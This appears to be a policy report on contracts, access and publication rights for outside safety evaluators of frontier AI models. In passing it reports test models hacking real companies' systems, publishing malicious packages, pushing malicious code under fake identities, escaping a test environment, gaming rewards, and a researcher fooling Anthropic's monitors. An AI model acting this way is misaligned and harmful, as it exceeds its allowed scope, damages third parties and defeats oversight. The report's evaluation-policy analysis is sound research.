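METR first got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025. If this two-year clause applied, METR could not freely discuss what it learned that day until November 2027, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. A disclosure that late could still show whether OpenAI's old safety claims were accurate, but it would be little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

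The excerpts contain no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no list of acceptable reasons for refusing. Under terms like these, a developer could block a report by not replying.

METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both begin with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. But METR adds in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It was also free to publish anything based only on public information.

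But METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat these evaluations as robust formal oversight. OpenAI also hasn't yet had to choose between honoring the informal understanding and launching a model, because although METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, neither report concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. If the review is only a check for trade secrets, it is unclear why the communications team needs to approve the text.

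### What other developers allow

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has collected publication terms from company documents and surveys. The table compares its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) with its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Developer | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | Same |
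| OpenAI | Evaluators may freely publish tests of the released model; results from before release need approval | Same |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff write the report; evaluators not named | Company publishes its own summary and has the final say on it; names three evaluators |
| Meta | No information | Not specified; company summarises Apollo Research's findings |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction | Not specified |
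| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval after release | Company commissioned no outside testing before release |

Much of this comes from the companies' own descriptions of their terms, and the contracts may be stricter or looser. OpenAI's position has barely changed. It gave Future of Life Institute (2025) nearly the same answers in July 2025, including that it has the final say on what goes into a system card.

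Z.ai reported the most generous publication terms. In the July 2025 survey, under its former name, Zhipu AI, it ticked a box saying it had promised to reproduce an independent report without redactions. But it declined to name its evaluators, and a year later it had commissioned no outside tests of its new model, so there were no commissioned results to publish.

Evaluators, as well as developers, sometimes choose to withhold findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave certain government tests by CAISI and UK AISI as examples.

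Company review also doesn't stop all criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) stated that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR still agreed that the risk was low. SecureBio published its finding about GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals after OpenAI had fixed the problem. Neither case shows what would happen if an evaluator wanted to announce a serious danger that the developer disputed or had not fixed.

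### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026, METR tried different terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which produced its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

The work had several phases, which METR describes in its summary:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about their abilities, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.
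2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report. METR sent them the draft to notify them, and made small changes for accuracy or to add information they offered. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published the report in May. Because the pilot examined companies instead of a single new model, no release date depended on the result.

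The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR included a redaction statement saying that nothing else important to its conclusions had been removed unless the report noted it. Such a statement is useful because the evaluator has seen the missing material and can tell readers whether it matters. METR used a similar statement in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident.

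The statement depends on METR's judgement of what is important, and METR set a fairly high threshold for importance. METR says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that these removals did not lead to a warning in the report.

A larger weakness was that any company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information, and if it left, METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth left after reading its private report.

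METR says it agreed to this because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this dependence affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR nonetheless stands by its conclusions.

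Leaving out a claim that is both weak and irrelevant is ordinary good editing. But an evaluator who wants to be invited back may judge more unflattering claims to be weak or irrelevant than an outsider would, and neither METR nor its readers can easily measure that. Avoiding comparisons between developers is more clearly harmful, because they would be very useful to someone deciding which developer to trust or which to regulate first.

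The pilot's report did include uncomfortable findings from a separate project started by an Anthropic employee. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The researcher's notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had also been reading them. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this, which is some evidence that a company will accept bad news about its safeguards when it invited the test.

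The pilot's terms haven't become the norm, even among the companies that accepted them. About five weeks after METR published the pilot report, its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation carried the same note about OpenAI's approval as its November 2025 evaluation. Anthropic also kept a veto over METR's later review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report.

### How a veto changes what a report means

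To see how much these terms matter, suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious problem. Outside evaluators test all 1,000 and find 160 of the 200 bad models (80%). They miss the other 40 and raise no false alarms.

If evaluators publish freely, 840 models get a favourable report, and 40 of those have a problem the tests missed. A reader who sees a favourable report can put the chance of a missed problem at 40 in 840, or 4.8%.

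Now suppose developers suppress every unfavourable report, and 30% of favourable reports never appear for harmless reasons, such as an evaluator being too busy to write one up. The models without a published report are then the 160 with unfavourable reports and 252 with favourable ones. Of those 252, 12 have a problem that the evaluation missed. In total, 172 of the 412 models are bad, so a model without a published report has a 42% chance of being bad.

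If developers can instead edit out bad findings, all 1,000 models get a favourable report, including the 200 that have a problem. A model with a favourable report then has a 20% chance of having a problem, the same as before testing.

| What happens to bad findings | What the reader sees | Risk of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator publishes them | Favourable report | 4.8% |
| Developer suppresses the report | Favourable report | 4.8% |
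| Developer suppresses the report | Nothing | 42% |
| Developer edits them out | Favourable report | 20% |

Suppression leaves the published reports as trustworthy as before, but readers have to notice which reports are missing, and they can do that only if they know a test took place. If there are another 1,000 models that nobody tested, 200 of them bad, the group without published reports grows to 1,412 models, 372 of them bad. A reader who can't tell which of these models were tested would put the risk that a tested one is bad at 26% instead of 42%. Silent exits cause this error, as does any contract that keeps its own existence confidential. Listing each evaluation publicly when it starts would prevent much of it.

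Editing is worse because it makes favourable reports less reliable, and better testing can't fix that. Suppose more time and deeper access let evaluators find 95% of problems. The risk after a favourable report would fall from 4.8% to 1.2% with free publication, but stay at 20% with full editing. The developer would still learn about the extra problems and might fix them, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's tests, but the public would have no better evidence.

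A developer's right to edit an evaluator's report makes favourable reports less convincing, even if the developer never uses it. If readers think there is a one-in-four chance that a bad finding would be edited out, they should put the risk after a favourable report at 9.1%, nearly double what it would be if the evaluator could publish freely. An honest developer would make its good results more convincing by giving up the right to edit.

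Real reports aren't simply good or bad, and developers can also soften a finding without removing it. A redaction statement helps with both problems because the evaluator can warn readers that the edits mattered, but readers still don't learn whether the edits made the findings look better or worse. In a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors, which could be true whether the evidence was reassuring or alarming.

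### What happened when drug companies controlled publication

Medicine has a long record of sponsors controlling the results of tests on their own products. Turner and colleagues reported one of the clearest cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, comparing 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration to what appeared in journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive instead | Unpublished |
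|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, but the FDA's figure for all the trials was 51%. Both problems from the worked example occurred: of the 36 disappointing trials, 22 were missing from the journals and 11 were presented as successes.

If bad findings about AI models were treated the same way, the risk would be about 10% after a favourable report and about 82% when nothing was published. This calculation only shows what a known pattern of distortion would do, and there is no evidence that AI developers behave this way. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the gap came from companies and authors not submitting results and how much came from journals rejecting them.

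Contracts let sponsors cause such gaps, and readers usually didn't know. In 2006, Gøtzsche and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of 44 industry-initiated trials that a Danish ethics committee had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols restricted the researchers' right to publish. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these restrictions. METR does much better by describing OpenAI's rights in its notes on independence at the top of the report.

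Researchers could detect the distortion in the antidepressant trials because the FDA held a full set of results, including unpublished ones. No public body holds an equivalent record of AI evaluations, so if a developer withheld an unfavorable report, outsiders would have no full record to compare the published reports with.

Universities eventually gained some protection by refusing the worst terms. When Mello and colleagues surveyed administrators at US medical schools for a 2005 article, more than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. Leading medical journals also set conditions to protect researchers' independence from sponsors. An AI evaluator has less bargaining power because there are only a few frontier developers and a company can turn to a more agreeable evaluator. Evaluators would have more power if they all refused to work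 without the same minimum terms.

### Why developers want to review reports

Developers have good reasons to see a report before the public does. A report on biological tests could include instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and one on safeguards could describe a jailbreak that still works. Evaluators may also learn how a company trains its models, which its rivals would like to know. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of sensitive intellectual property.

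Evaluators can themselves reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. But a careful evaluator may still not realise that a seemingly harmless number would reveal something important to a competitor.

Evaluators make mistakes too, especially when they have little time, and sometimes only the developer can spot them. In November 2025, METR could not have known that a bug might have affected its checkpoint until OpenAI told it.

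The best argument for review is that developers will share less without it. In the pilot, four companies gave METR unusually sensitive information, each knowing it could decide which parts of its own information METR would disclose. If METR had been free to publish everything, the companies would probably have shared much less, and METR's conclusions would have been weaker.

These arguments support letting developers see a draft and remove certain details, but not letting them control the evaluator's conclusions. A right to comment is enough to address factual errors, because a competent evaluator will want to correct them. If the two sides still disagree, the developer can publish its reply next to the report.

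The developer needs the power to remove specific passages that contain dangerous details or trade secrets. If it could only comment on them, an evaluator might wrongly insist on keeping them, and publication can't be undone. But the developer shouldn't be the only judge of what is dangerous, because, as the Future of Life Institute warns, companies may use hazardous information as a reason to limit transparency. A contract could send disputes about hazards to an outside expert with the right clearance, and let the evaluator tell readers whether a removal affected the findings.

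Delaying publication works better than banning it when the developer can fix the weakness. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish the details. The company gets time to protect its users, but it can't keep the flaw secret forever by ignoring it.

The hardest cases arise when the conclusion itself is secret. If an evaluator finds that an internal model is far ahead of anything on the market, publishing that finding would show rivals how far ahead the developer is. A company could reasonably ask the evaluator to wait until release, but waiting is a poor solution if the danger comes from using the model inside the company, as it did in METR's pilot. The evaluator might then need to tell a government body even if it can't tell the public.

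A time-limited right to comment also has to fit into a short evaluation. If an evaluator has ten business days and the report must come out on release day, a week of comments would use up half the testing time. The evaluator could instead publish a short statement of its conclusions at release and the full report a few weeks later. The comment period can also be shorter. In November 2025, METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report on a Friday and published the final one the next Wednesday, which left little time to argue over any serious disagreement.

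A law can decide what gets published instead of leaving it to the contract. Illinois will require large frontier developers to post a redacted copy of each annual audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with the first audits due from 2028.

### Evaluators who work without a contract

Evaluators can avoid these terms by testing a model after its release, without asking the developer. They can then publish their findings without anyone's approval. But testing a model's safeguards often involves making requests that the terms of use forbid, so the developer could close the evaluator's account or threaten legal action.

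Many researchers therefore want safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one stops the company from shutting down their accounts over the research. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop broadly agreed that AI evaluators needed more of both, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

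Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained at the workshop that existing protections cover security testing of software. They may protect someone who shows that a model leaks passwords, but may not protect someone who shows that it discriminates or gives harmful advice. Geiger wanted the law to cover these risks explicitly, and said real examples of researchers being scared off would help make the case. That is a fair criticism of the campaign for safe harbours, because it is hard to show how much research never took place.

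Evaluators also lack a standard way to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI research with professional security testing, which has rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when. If a flaw is in a model that hundreds of companies have built into their products, it isn't clear whom to tell first.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give some legal cover but often restrict publication. The Future of Life Institute describes the following terms:

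| Developer | What the bounty covers | What researchers may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks for harmful biological questions; security flaws | Only that the programme exists and that they took part |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5, April to June 2026) | Jailbreaks on biological risks | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings |
| Google | Security and abuse problems in AI products | Researchers choose the timing, but should give notice |
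| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Findings, after Meta has had reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | Ordinary security flaws, not model behaviour | Nothing until the company closes the report |

Google's terms come closest to a right to comment, since the company gets a warning but the researcher decides when to publish. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 and OpenAI up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that works across a whole set of questions, and both require secrecy. Secrecy is reasonable while a biological jailbreak still works, but it is harder to justify after the company has fixed it, when the details could help other developers find the same weakness. Meta promises legal protection only to researchers who act in good faith and follow all its rules, so researchers who test for anything beyond privacy and security may not be protected.

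A safe harbour protects people who use the access they already have, but it doesn't give them an unreleased model, a helpful-only version or the raw chain of thought. SecureBio, for example, could find GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals only because OpenAI had supplied a version with its biological filters switched off.

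## The costs of giving access and trials of secure access

Developers have reasons for limiting access that are unrelated to hiding bad results. For instance, the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that let SecureBio find weak refusals would have been dangerous if leaked. Some of these reasons are strong, but most justify controlling how evaluators use a model rather than denying them access.

### What developers stand to lose

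Theft of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is the most serious risk. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it for harmful purposes, and the developer can't get it back. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and notes that owners may restrict access even among their own staff. In 2026 Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Giving every evaluator a copy of the weights would undo much of this work. But evaluators can fine-tune a model or read some of its activations through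 an interface without holding the weights.

A developer's methods can leak more gradually, for example if a rival trains its own model on the developer's raw chains of thought. Apollo Research wants these in bulk but accepts that they carry some risk to intellectual property. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, Apollo suggests keeping them on machines the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave.

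Details of safeguards are also sensitive, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that documents describing them closely could help someone bypass them. That is a good reason to restrict who reads the documents, but evaluators can't judge a monitoring system without knowing what it misses. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public.

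Evaluations also take up staff time and computing power. To repeat a developer's test, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often difficult to provide. The people who can answer an evaluator's questions are probably busy preparing the release. A developer can avoid repeating some of this work by building one good interface and set of documents for all its evaluators.

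If evaluators start only when the final checkpoint is ready, a window of 20 business days could delay the release by four weeks. If they start earlier, the model may change before release. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun gaming its rewards and writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. An evaluator testing a checkpoint from those days would have studied behaviour that Anthropic was about to remove.

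Developers can reduce this problem by giving evaluators an early version of the model for debugging and elicitation, then the final version for the most important tests. Evaluators still need time to check that their prompts and tools work on the final version, but they don't have to start from scratch.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

In summer 2026, models in outside hacking tests affected real people and companies, which gave developers a stronger reason for caution. One set of incidents happened in an environment run by Irregular, which tests unreleased models for several developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The other set happened at AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would.

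| | Claude in Irregular's environment | Several models at AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reviewed | 141,006 (cyber tests that Anthropic's first review identified as possibly having internet access) | 122 |
| Runs with unauthorised actions | 6 in the first review | 10 |
| Most serious case | Claude entered a real company's database with several hundred rows of production data | An agent used fake identities to press for malicious code in a public software project |
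| How it came to light | A search of old transcripts | Security monitoring, within about three days |

The Irregular figures come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude gained access to the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In another, Claude put a malicious software package online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, among runs that the first review had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

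OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real website during an Irregular test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents the developers disclosed to the same underlying issue.

In the AISI incident, the project's maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

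Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs at AISI. This gap shows how poorly a rate from one setting can predict behaviour in another. It isn't evidence that one evaluator was more careless, because the tasks, instructions and internet access all differed.

These incidents justify much stricter containment, but they are a poor argument against deeper access. Nobody stole any weights, and the models could cause harm without white-box access because their safeguards had been lowered and they were connected to the internet. Keeping the tests inside the developer would not obviously have solved the problem either, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face that month had escaped from a test run by OpenAI itself.

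Lack of time may have made the problem at Irregular harder to catch. Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to return results from thousands of simulations, and the incidents tended to occur hundreds of steps into a run. Irregular doesn't blame its deadlines, and its staff chose the unlucky company name when they built the test. But Anthropic says it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and evaluators tend to cut such reviews when time is short.

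### New conditions for outside testing

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations live, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. METR published summaries on two new Claude models in September alone, so a two-month pause can easily span more than one release.

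In August, OpenAI announced that it would review its outside testing. The review would cover how the company approves requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when a test must stop.

Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. By the end of August it had resumed them under conditions for every evaluator that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

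- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before each evaluation.
- The model under test first looks for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

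These are sensible precautions, but they take time. An evaluator can prepare the prompts and monitor in advance, but can't complete the escape test before receiving the model. A one-day escape test would take up a third of a 72-hour turnaround. Developers could solve this by providing the model a few days earlier for safety checks and starting the evaluation window afterwards. The monitoring condition also requires more access, because an evaluator can't monitor reasoning that the developer hides.

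Cutting off the internet can also make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use it. A model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed outside it, so evaluators should report when they have removed a tool that attackers would have. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its declared scope.

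### Access without handing over the material

Structured access can give developers an alternative to handing over sensitive material or refusing access. An evaluator uses an interface that permits certain questions or operations while the owner keeps control of the material. Fine-tuning through an interface is one example. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes another, which the nonprofit demonstrated with the research group EleutherAI. It let outsiders query a non-public training dataset without seeing the sensitive data.

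The right controls depend on what the evaluator needs. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to produce a matrix of access types and their risks, along with ways to reduce those risks. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how OpenMined combines several privacy technologies in one system. These include differential privacy, which adds noise to results to hide individual records, and secure enclaves, which run agreed code on encrypted data so neither party sees the other's material.

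Ordinary API access sends an evaluator's private test questions to the developer's systems in readable form, a problem that enclaves could solve. If the developer promises not to store the questions, they are less likely to end up in later training, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep that promise.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a first attempt at a technical solution, a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and AISI. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. MINT Research reports that transferring the material and running the test took 1 minute 11 seconds. The pilot showed that the parts could work together, but neither side used material that it needed to keep secret.

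### How the double-blind trial worked

In August 2026, Google, AVERI, OpenMined and the benchmark consortium MLCommons announced a trial using real confidential material. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps private, on unused questions from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark. AVERI, which normally studies audits instead of running tests, acted as the evaluator. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

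The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics chip in Google's cloud, with Intel technology encrypting the main computer's memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the general procedure:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
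3. Both parties ask the enclave to identify its software. The chip signs a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the software, and each party compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects. This check is called attestation.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions of the model or test to practise on.
5. Each party sends its code and secret material to the enclave through an encrypted connection. The enclave keeps the material encrypted in memory, using a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end.
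6. Each party reviews the other's code. Either one can hide sensitive parts, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

In the main trial, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the trial is evidence about the method, but the public learned nothing new about Gemini's safety from it.

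### How strong the guarantees were

The trial did not fully follow step 6 of the procedure. Google's model relied on proprietary code, and the team judged that rebuilding it from open-source parts would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted an arrangement in which it couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the code used only approved functions.

Google, the developer, also had a larger role than it would in an ideal trial. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't rebuild Google's version of the operating system exactly, because the build requires private signing keys.

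None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report supports only the weaker claim that Google would have found it much harder to see them than with an ordinary API. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, disclose these weaknesses and plan to revisit them. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would reduce the developer's role, although Google would then have to trust that arrangement with its weights.

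Enclaves can also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which built a prototype for running safety benchmarks on Amazon's cloud, cites several known kinds of attack on this hardware. Attestation lets users refuse to send data to a version with a known weakness, but it can't protect them from undiscovered ones.

Speed is a smaller concern. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at less than 5%, but they base this on NVIDIA's 2023 work on the H100, not on measurements from this trial. At 5%, a batch of tests that normally takes 28 days would take about a day and a half longer. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The largest models also need many connected chips, which the trial didn't test.

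### Which access problems an enclave can solve

Enclaves are best suited to fixed tests with secret questions. An evaluator could compare each new model's scores on the same questions without giving the developer a chance to train on them. A government body could also use classified questions that it would never send through an ordinary API. The developer wouldn't have to give anyone a copy of the weights.

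An enclave doesn't give evaluators more time, and setting one up could take some of the limited time they have. The trial didn't have to fit between a final checkpoint and a release date, because Google had made Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite generally available in July 2025. For an evaluation before release, the parties would need to settle the contract and review most of the code in advance, then load the new weights when they were ready.

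Evaluators would also find it harder to change their approach as they learn. They could get approval for code that writes new questions in response to the model's answers, but if they wanted a new kind of analysis, the developer would have to review more code. If each review took a day, five rounds of changes would use up half of a ten-business-day window.

In principle, an enclave could let evaluators study a model's internals. Their code could read activations inside the enclave and release only a summary, such as how often a probe detected signs of sandbagging. The trial didn't attempt this, since AVERI received only the model's answers. Developers would want to limit what such code could release, because detailed activations might reveal how the model works. Such limits would suit planned measurements better than open-ended research, in which evaluators often don't know beforehand what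 they need to see.

A sealed enclave could help contain hacking tests, but the evaluator would have to put the simulated targets inside it too. If the developer can't see the prompts or answers, the evaluator has to do all the live monitoring. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could shut down automatically if a model changed its own weights or test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the process they describe takes the fingerprint as the software loads, so catching later changes would require further checks during the run.

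Attestation also doesn't prove that the developer has supplied the right model. It identifies the software in the enclave, but the developer could upload an early checkpoint by mistake or a safer version on purpose. To rule this out, someone would have to compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the model that customers use. The enclave can deliver the results only to the evaluator, but the contract still determines whether the evaluator may publish them.

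## Minimum terms in laws, codes and standards

Since 2025, the European Union, Illinois, the White House and evaluators have each set expectations that could shape contracts for outside evaluation. These expectations differ widely in legal force, and the best-known minimum, 20 business days, comes from a voluntary code.

### What the EU's code of practice requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) poses this risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations.

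The Act is binding. Developers can comply with it by following the Code or by other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

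Before releasing a model, a signatory normally has to let qualified outside evaluators test it. Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what evaluation teams need, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to outsiders:

- **Access:** as appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw output scores, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information:** evaluators get the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, again as appropriate.
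- **Time:** evaluators need enough to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests.
- **Other resources:** these include computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower scores.

How much time and access an evaluator gets therefore depends on what "appropriate" means. The Code's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing a risk, so a developer can't justify a short window by its launch date alone. A test of biological knowledge might need a helpful-only model but no gradients, while a search for sandbagging might need fine-tuning. But the developer decides first what is appropriate, and may weigh the security risks of deeper access. An evaluator who disagrees depends on the Commission to intervene.

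### Where the 20 business days came from

The Code gives "a period of at least 20 business days" as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Samwald and colleagues cite no study, survey or calculation for the figure. They also use 20 business days as an example of how long a developer might keep a public call for evaluators open. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they chose four working weeks as a convenient round number.

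The 20-day figure is at least plausible because, by AISI's 2024 estimates, it allows enough time for prepared tests and probably some of the slower work. But in the earlier worked example, an evaluator with 20 days and 10 simultaneous runs still had a 43% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring the time to suit the risk, the method and the method's novelty. An evaluator who has to invent a test could reasonably ask for more than 20 days.

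Appendix 3.4 doesn't specify when the 20 days begin. They cover designing tests as well as running them, so a developer could try to count days that the evaluator spent preparing before it had the model. The appendix also doesn't specify whether a new checkpoint restarts the count. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had nine weekdays from first access to its preliminary report, counting the first and last days, but only six with the checkpoint that OpenAI later called final.

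Either way, METR had less than half the time in the Code's example. METR's two ten-day Claude evaluations in September 2026 were also shorter than that example, even though the Commission's enforcement powers had begun by then. The same is true of every other evaluation window since late 2024 with known dates.

These short windows don't prove that a developer broke the rules, because the figure is an example, METR reuses many of its tests, and Anthropic may have given another evaluator more time. Still, a developer that offers half the example period should be able to explain why that was enough.

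The Commission is in a better position than the public to ask for that explanation. Before release, signatories must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The report must describe the access and other resources that outside evaluators received, unless the developer arranges for the evaluators to send those details directly. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

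### When developers can skip outside testing

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must create no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

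This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model. It is riskier when a developer describes a new flagship model as a minor update, because the developer decides whether the improvement matters, and an outside evaluation is one of the best ways to check that decision. A developer with weak elicitation could underestimate the improvement and then use its own low scores to avoid an evaluation that would have exposed the mistake.

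A signatory can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and couldn't find qualified ones. It then has to allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't automatically have to delay the release. The field is so small that a search could fail because the few suitable teams were busy with other models. Who counts as suitable also matters, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on this question.

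### Stronger publication rights after release

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release. The access covers the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

Developers must not train on these evaluators' tests without permission, and must not sue them or block their accounts for testing or publishing in good faith. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. These protections are close to the safe harbour that many researchers want, but they apply to evaluators to whom the developer has given access, and don't clearly cover someone who tests the public product uninvited.

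A developer can delay publication of these evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. This limit is about six weeks, or about half the 90 days usually allowed for software flaws.

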